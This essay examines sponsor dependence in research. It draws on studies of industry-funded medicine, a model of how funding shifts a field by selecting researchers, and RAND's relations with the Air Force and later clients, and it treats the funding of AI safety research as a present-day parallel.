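# Remedies for Sponsor Dependence: RAND's New Clients and the Funding of AI Safety Research

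## What is sponsor dependence, and how can a remedy be tested?

Sponsor dependence means that a research body could not survive or do its work if one sponsor withdrew. A sponsor is a person or organization that either pays for research and has a stake in the result, or supplies access or data that the research cannot do without. For example, if a professor on a state salary can study a company's product only through an account the company grants, that company is a sponsor even if it pays nothing.

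An institute is dependent if its sponsor could distort its work. That doesn't make the work biased, since the sponsor may want to hear the truth or may never read the reports, but outsiders usually can't tell whether the sponsor has interfered.

RAND, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, is an early American case of sponsor dependence. At first, all its funding came from Project RAND, a broad Air Force research contract that began in 1946. RAND quarreled with the Air Force at times, and in the 1960s it took on other clients, chiefly the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the civilian leadership of the Pentagon.

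AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, is a present-day case of sponsor dependence. A few donors pay for much of it. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna mainly fund. The other important sponsors are the AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ their own safety researchers and decide how closely outsiders may examine their models.

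The Air Force and AI labs have different interests as sponsors. The Air Force was paying for advice on its own weapons and plans, and bad advice could have led it to lose a war. An AI lab that pays for safety research, or permits it, is having its own product examined, and an unwelcome result may delay a release or lead to new regulation.

### The channels of influence

A sponsor can influence research at several stages, starting with the choice of questions. The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), include examples from Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research at the University of Colorado. Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Five tobacco companies funded the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose peer-reviewed projects studied topics such as carpet fumes and whether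 office plants improve the air, but not secondhand smoke. The center did fund work on secondhand smoke, but that work skipped peer review and was used in court cases. Bero calls projects like those on carpets and plants "distracting research". Their findings may be true, but the harm is that other questions go unstudied.

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about social media. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of labels and "nudges" that might stop users from sharing falsehoods, while outside researchers had almost no way to study the recommendation algorithms. The article is a Perspective that argues a case, so it is more useful for identifying mechanisms of industry influence than for estimating how common they are.

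A sponsor can also influence a field by funding researchers who already lean its way. This selection effect doesn't require anyone to change their views or do bad science. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that scientists choose different methods and questions for their own reasons, and some of those methods tend to produce results that an industry likes.

A sponsor that controls data or access has power even over researchers it does not pay. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the two academic leads of a large study of Facebook and the 2020 US election already had ties to Meta and could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data program. Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent rapporteur called the arrangement "independence by permission". In medicine, the sponsor's power often comes from contracts. *Are investigators'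 access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* compared the protocols of 32 trials sponsored only by industry with the documents that patients sign. The sponsor owned the data in 19 trials, ownership was unclear in the other 13, and 29 protocols explicitly limited the investigators' right to publish. Company staff often do the analysis as well. Among the 600 trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, industry analysts took part in 280 and worked alone in 125.

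Pressure on wording and outright suppression come later, once a funder has seen a result it dislikes. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers from 208 trials of programs on diet, exercise, smoking, drugs and sexual health. Half replied. Six said that the funder had asked them to alter their conclusions, and nine said that the funder had been reluctant to see "unfavourable" results published. Overall, 18 of 98 respondents reported at least one of seven kinds of interference. The true rate among the 208 could be from 9 to 59 percent, depending on how many of those who didn't reply had experienced interference. Half of the reports concerned government agencies with business other than research, and none concerned industry or philanthropic funders. The numbers are too small to rank types of funder, but they are reason not to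 assume that public money is harmless. This is relevant to RAND, whose sponsor was an armed service. The survey also found its respondents through published papers, so it could not include any trial that a funder had suppressed completely.

The last channel needs no action by the sponsor. In 2003, members of the US Congress attacked a set of research grants, mostly on sexual behavior and drug use, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. The NIH defended every grant and withdrew none. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, later surveyed the targeted scientists, and 82 of 162 replied. Half of the respondents kept words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" out of the titles and abstracts of their applications. About a quarter had reframed or dropped studies, and four had changed jobs or careers because of the attacks. A tenth felt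 proud to have been attacked, though Kempner notes that even the defiant scientists censored themselves. Counting cancelled grants would have missed these reported changes, although the survey had no comparison group and relied on people's own accounts of their motives.

### Does sponsorship go with different results?

The best evidence comes from medicine, where papers usually disclose who funded them and many trials address nearly the same question. In 2017 Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of drug and device studies by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. It drew on 75 papers, each of which compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

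Lundh and colleagues reported the differences as risk ratios, which divide the share of industry-sponsored studies with some feature by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio for favorable efficacy results was 1.27, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. Hypothetically, if 60 of every 100 independent studies favored a drug, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The ratio for favorable overall conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Sponsored studies also had conclusions that matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). The review's evidence on harms was inconclusive, with four papers giving a ratio of 1.37 and an interval of 0.64 to 2.93.

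The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in randomization, concealment of allocation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding. The standard checks for bias therefore miss whatever tilts the results. One possible cause is the choice of what to compare a drug with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another product of the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be flawlessly run without testing the drug against a competitor's product that might work better.

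The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. Nineteen papers on the size of drug effects gave mixed findings that the reviewers could not pool. The comparison is also observational, since nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random. Companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed, so some of the gap may reflect good guesses about which drugs work. Good guesses explain the mismatch between results and conclusions less well, because authors wrote those conclusions about data they already had.

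The pattern extends beyond drugs to nutrition research. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies sponsored solely by industry had an unfavorable outcome, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed funding or no industry funding. But all of this evidence concerns commercial products and measurable health effects, so applying it to strategic analysis for the Air Force, or to research on the risks of AI, is an argument from analogy. The analogy seems to me close enough to justify suspicion, but too loose to apply any of the specific figures to those fields.

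### How an honest field can shift

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that sponsorship can lead a whole field astray even if no researcher shades a result, knowingly or not. Their historical case is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Doctors prescribed them widely in the 1980s because they believed that suppressing the irregularity would prevent heart attacks. A large randomized trial then showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die, and by one estimate they caused at least tens of thousands of deaths.

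Cardiologists had disagreed from the start about how to test these drugs. A group around Bernard Lown at Harvard counted deaths, which takes years and a great deal of money, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats went away, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. Morganroth used the same methods before and after he was funded. After Winkle began to suspect deadly side effects and test more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and the quick measure became standard, even among scientists with no industry money.

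Holman and Bruner built a computer model to show that selection alone could do this. In the model, money cannot affect anyone's judgment.

1. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments, A and B. A is better: it succeeds half the time, B 45 percent of the time. In each round every researcher tries whichever treatment he or she thinks better, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule on the results, both their own and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
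2. Researchers differ in output, from 50 to 100 trials a round.
3. They also differ in method. Each has a personal success rate for A and for B, drawn at random from a normal distribution around the true rate. The variance of that distribution measures how diverse the field's methods are. With enough diversity, some researchers have a method by which B looks better than A.
4. In each round there is a 2 percent chance that one researcher leaves. The newcomer takes over the method of an existing researcher, and the chance of picking any given one is proportional to that person's output.
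5. A company that sells B now funds everyone whose method makes B look better than it is by more than a set margin. The money buys extra trials and does nothing else.

Company funding lowered the share of researchers who ended up using the better treatment, and more funding lowered it further. When all the researchers used the same method, the company could not select among them by method, so its funding did not have this effect. Differences in method also did some harm when there was no sponsor.

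In a made-up example, ten researchers each run ten studies a year on a drug that does not work. Six of them count deaths, and three in ten of their studies favor the drug by chance. The other four use a quick measure, and seven in ten of their studies favor it. In total, 18 + 28 = 46 of the year's 100 studies favor the drug. A company then pays each of the four to run ten more studies a year.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Quick studies | Death-count studies | Share favoring the drug |
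|---|---|---|---|
| No sponsor | 40 | 60 | 46% |
| Company funds the four quick-measure researchers | 80 | 60 | 53% |
| A generation later, with six quick-measure researchers, all funded | 120 | 40 | 60% |

The majority has shifted to quick studies, which now make up 80 of the 140, although no researcher has changed a method or a sentence. The third row shows the effect of training. With that share of quick studies, a newcomer has a 57 percent chance of learning the quick measure, so after a full turnover about six of the ten researchers use it.

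No one in this example has broken a rule on personal integrity. All ten researchers could truthfully sign a statement that the sponsor had no influence on their design, data or conclusions. Holman and Bruner make a similar point about a 2014 set of guidelines for scientists who take industry money, which recommends protection for whistle-blowers, freedom to publish, a mix of funders and independent oversight. They do not object to any of these measures, but even perfect compliance would not remove the selection effect, because the bias arises in the decision about whom to fund.

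Honest public money can even make the problem worse. Suppose a public agency in the invented field pays for 40 more studies in the year the company starts funding, and gives them to the most productive researchers, who are the four the company already supports. The favorable share rises from 53 to 57 percent. If the agency instead ignores company-paid studies when it judges productivity, all ten researchers look equally productive, it spreads the money evenly, and the share falls to 51 percent. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, rewarding raw output also harmed the field, while disregarding industry-paid output helped it considerably.

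The model shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does. Its researchers never discover that their own method is skewed, whereas real researchers often argue about methods. In the heart-drug case, the field did correct itself, and industry-funded scientists helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The company in the model also knows exactly whose method favors its product, but a real sponsor has to guess, though a record of favorable papers would be a decent guide. Even a donor who sincerely backs the researchers they think have the soundest views sets off the same process, and the field drifts toward the donor's opinion whether or not it is right.

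### Three tests for a remedy

A remedy for sponsor dependence should make an observable difference, which three tests can check. The survival test is whether the research body could survive losing its largest sponsor. The findings test is whether findings that hurt the sponsor appeared without lasting penalty. The questions test is whether the body studied questions that the sponsor would not have chosen. Each test can give the wrong answer when used alone.

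The survival test is the easiest to apply, since it needs little more than a set of accounts. But it treats sponsors as separate when they often want the same thing. The Center for Indoor Air Research might well have survived the loss of any one of its five funders, but all five sold tobacco. The test can also wrongly fail an institute with a single sponsor, since the institute may work quite freely if that sponsor is patient or badly needs the answer.

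A published report that embarrassed the sponsor is more direct evidence, and much better evidence than a policy that promises freedom to publish. A record with no punishments is harder to interpret, because the sponsor may tolerate unwelcome findings or may have chosen researchers unlikely to produce any. The scientists in Kempner's survey lost no grants, but a quarter of them still changed what they studied. Penalties can also come late and look like something else, such as when a sponsor quietly doesn't renew a contract, which is why the test includes the word "lasting".

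The questions test can detect the selection effect and self-censorship, which the other two tests can miss. It is also the hardest to apply, because it depends on what a sponsor would have chosen, and sponsors seldom record that publicly. Much of what Bero could report about the tobacco industry's plans became public only when lawsuits forced the companies to release their files. A wide range of topics is poor evidence of freedom. Research on carpet fumes and office plants can make a center seem to follow its curiosity even if it avoids a particular topic. Researchers may also study an awkward question with a method that is unlikely to answer it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of experiments in which people leave a social network for a few weeks, which may provide little evidence about harms that build up over years.

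All three tests also miss some of the damage when they are applied to a single institute. Morganroth's group might have done well on the findings test, since it published what it found and nobody stopped it. The damage showed in Winkle's cancelled contracts and in the slower studies that never received comparable funding. So the tests have to cover people who lost a sponsor's support or never had it, as well as those who kept it.

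## How independent was RAND while the Air Force paid for it?

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted to keep civilian scientists working on air power after the war. In 1946 he put $10 million of unspent war money into a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company for Project RAND, enough to last about four years. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, quotes the contract's description of the project as "a continuing program of scientific study and research" that would supply "independent objective analyses". The contract did not otherwise specify what RAND had to deliver.

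RAND's loose contract kept one unwelcome report from putting its money in doubt, because the Air Force (the Army Air Forces until 1947) had bought years of work in advance without specifying it. A sponsor who orders a particular report can reject it and not order another. The protection lasted only until the contract came up for renewal, and RAND did take some orders. General Curtis LeMay, who supervised the project, knew that the Navy had commissioned two reports on satellites, and he gave RAND three weeks to write its own. RAND's report beat the Navy's by two days, according to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), a volume of essays for the project's fiftieth anniversary.

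Project RAND began as a division of Douglas, which built military aircraft. By 1948 Douglas's managers feared that employing the Air Force's advisers was hurting their bids for Air Force contracts, because it looked like a conflict of interest. RAND's researchers were uncomfortable there too. In May 1948 RAND became a separate nonprofit corporation, with an interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation, which also pledged to back RAND's credit with commercial lenders. This capital let RAND put up its own building in Santa Monica.

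Incorporation removed Douglas's commercial interest but did less to reduce RAND's dependence on the Air Force. RAND now had its own trustees and hired its own staff, so the Air Force could not reassign or dismiss an analyst it disliked, though it could still stop paying RAND. The Ford loan gave RAND some start-up capital from outside the Air Force, but it could not have replaced the yearly contract.

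The contracts also paid RAND a fee on top of its costs, and RAND could spend the fee as it liked. Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* describes a cycle in which fees paid for basic research, which then improved RAND's studies for clients. One former employee remembered that the fees also paid for first-class plane tickets to Washington.

RAND's freedom to choose topics had limits that its staff understood. *Early RAND* (Digby, 2001), a collection of recollections by former staff, includes an account by Ed Barlow, who joined in 1948. Barlow recalled that Franklin Collbohm, RAND's president until 1967, would not let the Air Force tell RAND what to study or what to conclude. But Collbohm also believed that RAND should have only one client, and the staff understood that they would not discuss their findings outside Air Force circles. In 1960 Barlow told Collbohm that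 he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something else. Collbohm said he could, but there would be no money to pay him.

### How much of RAND's money came from the Air Force?

Prasad and Schneider give two sets of figures, which measure different things. They write that the Air Force supplied 95 percent of RAND's outside funding when RAND started and 68 percent in 1959. They also write that in the 1950s Air Force contracts accounted for 56 percent of RAND's work and other sponsors for 7 percent, figures they take from the political scientist Bruce L. R. Smith's book-length case study, *The RAND Corporation* (1966). Hounshell describes the Air Force simply as RAND's principal supporter until 1962.

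The two pairs of figures can be reconciled. The first counts money from sponsors, while the second counts work, including work that no sponsor had bought, and so leaves 37 percent unassigned. Without that share, the Air Force accounts for 56 of the remaining 63 points, or 89 percent, which falls between the 95 percent of the early days and the 68 percent of 1959.

Prasad and Schneider treat the remaining 37 percent as capacity that RAND could devote to its own basic research. Fees alone could hardly have covered that. If the two kinds of work cost about the same, RAND would have needed a fee of about 59 percent on top of cost for 63 units of paid work to support 37 unpaid ones. RAND probably did much of its self-chosen research under the Project RAND contract, since the founders had agreed that RAND should pick its own subjects as far as possible. Either way, the money came mainly from the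 Air Force, so the 56 percent does not show that RAND could have lost its sponsor and kept nearly half its work.

RAND had one other substantial sponsor early on, the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear research and after 1950 became the main funder of RAND's Nuclear Physics Department. The secrecy rules that came with the Commission's data eventually cut the department off from the rest of RAND. Even with this funding, RAND as a whole would clearly have failed the survival test in the 1950s.

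### Studies the Air Force did not want

RAND finished its first big study of an air war soon after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Edwin Paxson's team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find which did the most damage per dollar, and recommended large numbers of cheap bombers of a Second World War type. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, had hoped for a much more advanced plane and hated the result. They also had better reasons to object, since Paxson's team had assumed a single strike and ignored how little bomb material the country had. A sponsor's anger therefore doesn't show that the research was right. The Air Force kept paying RAND despite its objections.

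The study that earned RAND its reputation for independence began with a 1951 Air Force request for help choosing sites for new overseas bomber bases. The first jet bombers had a short range, so many had to be stationed near the Soviet Union. Air Force planners assumed they would have enough warning of an attack to get the bombers away before it arrived. They expected RAND to recommend bases that would make an American first strike as effective as possible.

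Albert Wohlstetter's team asked what would be left if the Soviets struck first. At the time, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers, had 32 bases across Europe and Asia. The team found that SAC's radar could miss low-flying Soviet planes, which might then destroy the American bombers on the ground. It recommended keeping the bombers in the United States, spread over several sites, with aerial refueling to extend their range and better protection for critical facilities. This clearly passes the questions test, because the team answered a question that the Air Force hadn't asked or thought important.

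LeMay, who by then commanded SAC, resisted. Prasad and Schneider argue that he did so because bases at home would have forced him to share authority with the rest of the Air Force. He proposed several alternatives that would have kept the bombers under SAC's control, but none fully dealt with the weakness the team had found. Wohlstetter then appealed over his head to Defense Secretary Charles Wilson and General Nathan Twining. Twining was the Air Force's chief of staff when the study came out in 1954, so part of the appeal was to the head of the service that was paying RAND. Prasad and Schneider call him chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but he didn't take that post until 1957.

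This route was open because RAND's contract was with Air Force headquarters, and SAC was one command within the service, with its own interests. Researchers paid by a company to do a similar study of its product might have nobody comparable to appeal to. The route also depended on access that the Air Force granted. In an interview held by the Columbia University Oral History Research Office (2006), Frank Stanton, a broadcasting executive who sat on RAND's board, recalled that the most senior Air Force officials met the trustees and sat in on briefings with them. He thought that without such attention RAND had no way of getting its work implemented or even considered.

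Accounts differ on how fully Wohlstetter succeeded. Prasad and Schneider write that Wilson and Twining accepted the recommendations in full. According to RAND's own volume, the Air Force resisted at first and heeded the advice around 1960, when Harry Rowen of RAND argued that the new Atlas missile should go into protected underground silos. This version is more believable because it is less flattering to RAND. In both accounts, the finding reached people who could act on it, and neither mentions any punishment of Wohlstetter's team.

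Polaris, the Navy's plan to put nuclear missiles on submarines, was a harder test because it would take over part of a mission that the Air Force regarded as its own. According to Prasad and Schneider, the Air Force commissioned RAND to show that Polaris was inferior to bombers, and RAND found it superior. In 1959, another RAND study questioned the effectiveness of the B-70, a very fast bomber that the Air Force was developing. Prasad and Schneider don't name the officers who objected or describe any direct reprisal for either study, but they treat both as part of a series of disputes that wore down the relationship. The Kennedy administration later cut the B-70 back to a few prototypes, although it had plenty of reasons besides RAND's analysis.

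The Strategic Offensive Forces Study of 1958 fared differently. Barlow led it for the Air Force and took its recommendations on future air power to General Thomas White, the chief of staff. James Digby, who compiled *Early RAND* and worked at RAND for 40 years, recounts the study in the anniversary volume without mentioning a quarrel over it. William Kaufmann turned his part of the study into a briefing on "counterforce", aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces. The briefing helped make him influential in the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961. The study is weak evidence about the findings test because it apparently produced no finding that the Air Force badly wanted to suppress.

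The Air Force interfered with at least one other set of results. In the late 1950s a RAND team led by Fritz Sallagar used an invented crisis in Iran to examine how a limited nuclear war might be fought. Official thinking at the time concerned all-out war between the superpowers, and the Air Staff, the service's headquarters staff, delayed the reports, though they eventually came out. Secrecy made such a delay easy to impose, and a list of publications would not show it.

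Some criticism reached the public directly. RAND economists led by Burton Klein studied how new weapons were developed, when part of the Air Force wanted to plan a weapon and its production line together from the start. The group concluded that technical progress was too unpredictable for that. Klein briefed the Air Force and then published the argument under his own name in *Fortune* in 1958, complaining that military research was too tightly directed and controlled. Collbohm had encouraged the project. Evidently the understanding that findings stayed within Air Force circles had exceptions, at least when the subject was management and the argument needed no secret data.

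These cases come largely from RAND's admirers and former staff, who have every reason to remember the battles they won. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst, writes more candidly in the anniversary volume about what happened before a study reached the Air Force. People with radical ideas had to get past skeptical colleagues and managers who worried about challenging clients. Builder thinks RAND's reputation for innovation owes more to the people willing to fight for their ideas than to RAND itself. We can't know how many studies less stubborn people dropped.

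### How the Air Force pushed back

In 1959 the Air Force froze RAND's budget. It may have been punishing RAND for Polaris, the B-70 and other irritations, but its own budget had also been shrinking since 1955, both in dollars and relative to the rest of the defense establishment. Prasad and Schneider say only that the freeze was "presumably" due to both causes. Because the motive is uncertain, the freeze isn't a clear failure of the findings test.

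RAND was also in trouble with Congress. A 1958 RAND book, *Strategic Surrender*, examined the conditions under which countries had surrendered. Senators attacked it as a plan for American surrender, and the Senate voted 88 to 2 to forbid spending federal money on studying that subject. The Air Force depended on Congress for its budget, and RAND's managers could see that a misreading of one historical study might threaten RAND's.

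In the early 1960s the quarrel shifted from what RAND found to whom it worked for. McNamara hired Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's Economics Department, as his comptroller and brought in other RAND analysts, who used RAND's methods to examine the weapons and budgets that the armed services proposed. The Office of the Secretary of Defense also bought research from RAND directly, including through its International Security Affairs office (ISA), which dealt with alliances and foreign policy. Air Force leaders had accepted RAND's criticism when it worked for them alone, but now it also worked for the civilians who decided whether the Air Force got its weapons.

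The dispute over ISA exposed a tension in Collbohm's idea of independence. He wanted RAND to be free of the Air Force's views but loyal to it as a client, and he thought the loyalty made the freedom tolerable. An officer can hear that a bomber is a bad idea more calmly if he trusts the analyst not to tell his rivals. Working for ISA broke that understanding even when RAND's research hadn't changed. Hounshell concludes that OSD's growing support for research that often conflicted with the Air Force's position helped alienate the Air Force, which had created RAND and was its main patron.

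Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, tried to control RAND directly by imposing tighter terms, at a time when Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on outside consultants. In April 1962 his deputy, Max Golden, met Collbohm to look for a compromise. Collbohm told him that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it immediately. Golden reported that he had agreed to the old terms "with a gun at our head" because the Air Force, unlike RAND, could not put the national interest at risk.

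George Tanham, who worked in RAND's Washington office, remembered what is probably the same quarrel, though he did not name the Secretary. Over martinis the night before a meeting, Collbohm told Tanham he would close RAND if the Secretary did not give in. Tanham protested that younger people like him depended on RAND for their livelihoods. Collbohm said he understood, but that giving in would lead to RAND's decline. The next day he came back smiling and said the Secretary had agreed with him.

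The threat worked because by the early 1960s the Air Force relied heavily on RAND's analysis and could not quickly replace it. RAND would have lost everything in a break, but the Air Force would have lost enough that it preferred to give in. This kind of protection requires an unusual leader who would rather destroy the institution than accept the sponsor's terms, and who can convince the sponsor of that. It also gives the sponsor a reason to find a substitute. Over the following years the Air Force committed itself to building up its own systems analysis, largely independent of RAND, which may have been a lasting penalty for the threat. In 1966 RAND decided to diversify.

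### Smith's explanation

Smith argued in 1966 that RAND succeeded because it avoided complete dependence on its sponsor, a view that the political theorist Philip Green soon disputed. The best evidence for Smith's view is how RAND was organized. It had its own trustees, some outside capital, and a contract that left most choices to RAND. It also refused work that would have tied it more closely to the Air Force. In the early 1950s senior officials asked whether RAND would take charge of engineering the first intercontinental missile, which would have made it a manager of a weapon it was supposed to judge. Some of its staff wanted to accept. In an account in Digby's collection, Bruno Augenstein, who led RAND's missile work, says that Collbohm quickly turned the offer down because it would change RAND unacceptably.

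The funding record fits Smith's thesis less well. Wohlstetter's team did the base study when nearly all of RAND's sponsored work came from the Air Force, while the budget freeze and Zuckert's attempt at control came after the Air Force's share had fallen. If a smaller share had made RAND more independent, these events should have come in roughly the reverse order. The sequence doesn't settle the question, since tighter budgets and a new Secretary of Defense arrived at about the same time. But it suggests that the terms of the contract, and the Air Force's need for good advice, protected RAND more than its few other clients did. Smith can still be right if "complete dependence" refers more to control over people and topics than to the share of income.

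Neither version explains how RAND came to share so much of its sponsor's outlook. The journalist Alex Abella, whom Prasad and Schneider quote, wrote that RAND gave recruits no test of ideological correctness because "none was needed", since the people who joined already accepted its picture of a life-and-death struggle with the Soviet Union. This was a selection effect, so the Air Force did not have to enforce the outlook. RAND's analysts repeatedly defied the Air Force on questions such as where to put the bombers and whether a submarine could do the job better, but they examined the Soviet threat itself less closely. Hounshell finds that Cold War assumptions shaped which problems the analysts chose and how they approached them. In 1960 several analysts helped the Kennedy campaign promote the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

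## Did new clients free RAND from sponsor influence?

RAND's first new clients were mostly other parts of the defense establishment. Prasad and Schneider list OSD's comptroller and its International Security Affairs office (ISA), the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and the Atomic Energy Commission, along with NASA, the National Science Foundation, the NIH and the Ford Foundation. The Air Force's share of RAND's outside funding had already fallen in the 1950s, but the subjects RAND studied hardly changed. As late as 1966, Time magazine wrote that Collbohm had put 95 percent of RAND's brainpower into purely military research.

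Some of the new buyers were RAND alumni. Hitch was the comptroller, and Henry "Harry" Rowen, of the Atlas missile debate, became a deputy assistant secretary in ISA. They already valued RAND's methods, so they were easy to win as clients and unlikely to question how RAND worked.

RAND's move into social research began in 1965, when Henry Loomis, the deputy commissioner of education, asked it to study teaching techniques. Collbohm, who wanted to stay with military analysis, refused the offer, but the trustees disagreed. Some accounts date the trustees' decision to that year, while others give July 14, 1966. The earlier date fits the quarrel over Loomis's offer, and the later one probably marks the formal commitment, because the trustees settled who would run RAND next at about that time. Time reported in mid-1966 that Collbohm would retire at the end of the year and that Rowen would succeed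 him. Prasad and Schneider say that the board pushed Collbohm out.

Rowen told Time that there was a "great need" for better analysis of public policy and that RAND could supply it. In 1965 President Johnson had ordered nearly all executive agencies to adopt the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, which RAND alumni had introduced at the Pentagon to find the cheapest way of reaching a given goal. Agencies now had to justify their programs in RAND's terms, which gave them an obvious reason to hire RAND.

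| Date | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's start | Outside funding that came from the Air Force | 95% | Prasad and Schneider |
| 1959 | Outside funding that came from the Air Force | 68% | Prasad and Schneider |
| 1966 | Staff effort spent on military research | 95% | Time |
| 1972 | Projects related to social science | Almost half | Prasad and Schneider |

The rows measure different things, so they don't form a trend line. Half the projects may not have brought in half the income, since a study for a city could be much smaller than one for the Pentagon. Still, RAND changed its funders several years before it changed its subjects. By 1972 it could probably have survived losing the Air Force, though at a smaller size, but losing the whole Pentagon would have been far more dangerous.

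### Two answers about the Viet Cong

RAND's work on the Vietnam War is a good test of whether a second defense client made it less dependent on its sponsors. *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010) reviews a nearly 700-page history of that work. RAND commissioned the history from Elliott, who had interviewed prisoners and defectors for RAND in Saigon. She discovered that a "file-clearing effort" had destroyed much of the internal correspondence, and she had no clearance to read classified papers. Her history therefore relies on interviews, which are a poor guide to what sponsors and managers told each other in private.

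In late 1963 Rowen, then still at the Pentagon, set aside money for RAND to do a small study of the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents in South Vietnam. McNamara wanted to know who they were and what motivated them. Joe Zasloff, an academic who knew Vietnam well, first wrote a report from a desk in Washington. It followed the official view that the government in Hanoi controlled the insurgency. In 1964 he and John Donnell interviewed captured insurgents in Vietnam, and their view of the insurgency changed.

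Zasloff and Donnell now thought the core of the Viet Cong was men in their thirties who had lived through the war against France and believed they were fighting for social justice and land for the peasants. In much of the countryside, the Viet Cong already acted as the government. Peasants were angry about the violence, above all air power, and Zasloff and Donnell saw a strong correlation between the use of firepower and support for the Viet Cong. They presented these findings to General William Westmoreland and other American commanders in Saigon, most of whom sat in stunned silence, and then repeated them around Washington.

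RAND published the report in March 1965, the month the first American ground troops landed. Nothing in the reviews suggests that OSD punished anyone for it. McNamara and his aide John McNaughton shared its pessimism, but it offered no alternative to escalation. Robert Brigham, one of the reviewers, calls it "a bombshell that produced no damage". This case passes the findings test. OSD's money also widened the range of questions RAND studied, since the Air Force alone would hardly have paid for a study of whether bombing helped the enemy recruit.

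Some of RAND's top administrators concluded instead that reports had to be "actionable" to matter. Guy Pauker, who oversaw many RAND projects, wanted to stop asking what made the Viet Cong strong and ask what they feared. Several researchers avoided the new direction, but Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union, took it up.

Within a few months Gouré announced that Zasloff and Donnell had been too cynical. He said the evidence contained no case of a Vietnamese who had joined the insurgency directly because bombing or shelling had hurt civilians. He thought most peasants were neutral and would cooperate with whoever controlled their area, so heavier use of air power could weaken the Viet Cong and open the way for ground attacks. His standard of proof was odd, since it excluded anyone who had joined over land, family and a ruined village together. A correlation like the one Zasloff and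 Donnell saw could exist even if nobody had joined because of the attacks alone.

After Gouré's first report, RAND's research budget for Vietnam grew almost immediately from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the Air Force. The charge that his findings suited the air war rests mainly on this funding. The Air Force was not the official client, however, which complicates the charge. *Some findings of the Viet Cong motivation and morale study* (Gouré, Russo and Scott, 1966), which covers the second half of 1965, names ISA and ARPA as the offices RAND prepared it for.

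Nobody has shown that the Air Force asked for Gouré's conclusion, and it may not have needed to. RAND's own managers changed the question and chose a man eager to influence the war before the money arrived. Konrad Kellen, who in effect succeeded Gouré, remembered him as already committed. In a recorded interview with Elliott, which Gladwell plays in *Saigon, 1965*, an episode of his history podcast, Kellen says he quickly felt that Gouré was "extremely partisan" for the South and that this was part of Gouré's job. A partisan for South Vietnam could sincerely believe in bombing its enemies. The selection effect works just as well when the people selected are sincere, and increasing a budget tenfold encourages a conclusion more effectively than ordering someone to reach it.

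RAND did eventually correct this. Many colleagues attacked Gouré's methods and conclusions, government intelligence studies contradicted him on air power, and RAND removed him from the project. Later studies of the Vietnamese provinces again contradicted official claims. Bing West, Charlie Benoit and David Elliott, Mai Elliott's husband, concluded that the program to "pacify" the countryside had partly emptied it by using firepower to drive peasants into government areas. Their work also cast doubt on the surveys that officials used to measure security in the hamlets. RAND could still produce findings its clients didn't want, but it was slow to stop work that pleased them. By the time it removed Gouré, he had presumably already told his clients what he thought they should do.

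### New York City

RAND began working for New York City in 1968, and the two set up the New York City-RAND Institute the next year. The city was about as different from the Air Force as a client could be. It was civilian, the work concerned public services, and a free press was watching, but RAND found the city harder to work for than the Pentagon.

Mayor John Lindsay wanted RAND's help with a Police Department in trouble over narcotics scams, corruption and brutality. RAND found that when officers were charged with committing a crime or abusing a citizen, fewer than 5 percent of cases ended in anything worse than a reprimand. Someone leaked this finding to *The New York Times*. Prasad and Schneider write that the leak strengthened a belief among the police that RAND was the mayor's mouthpiece, and that pressure from the police union forced RAND to retract its proposed reforms.

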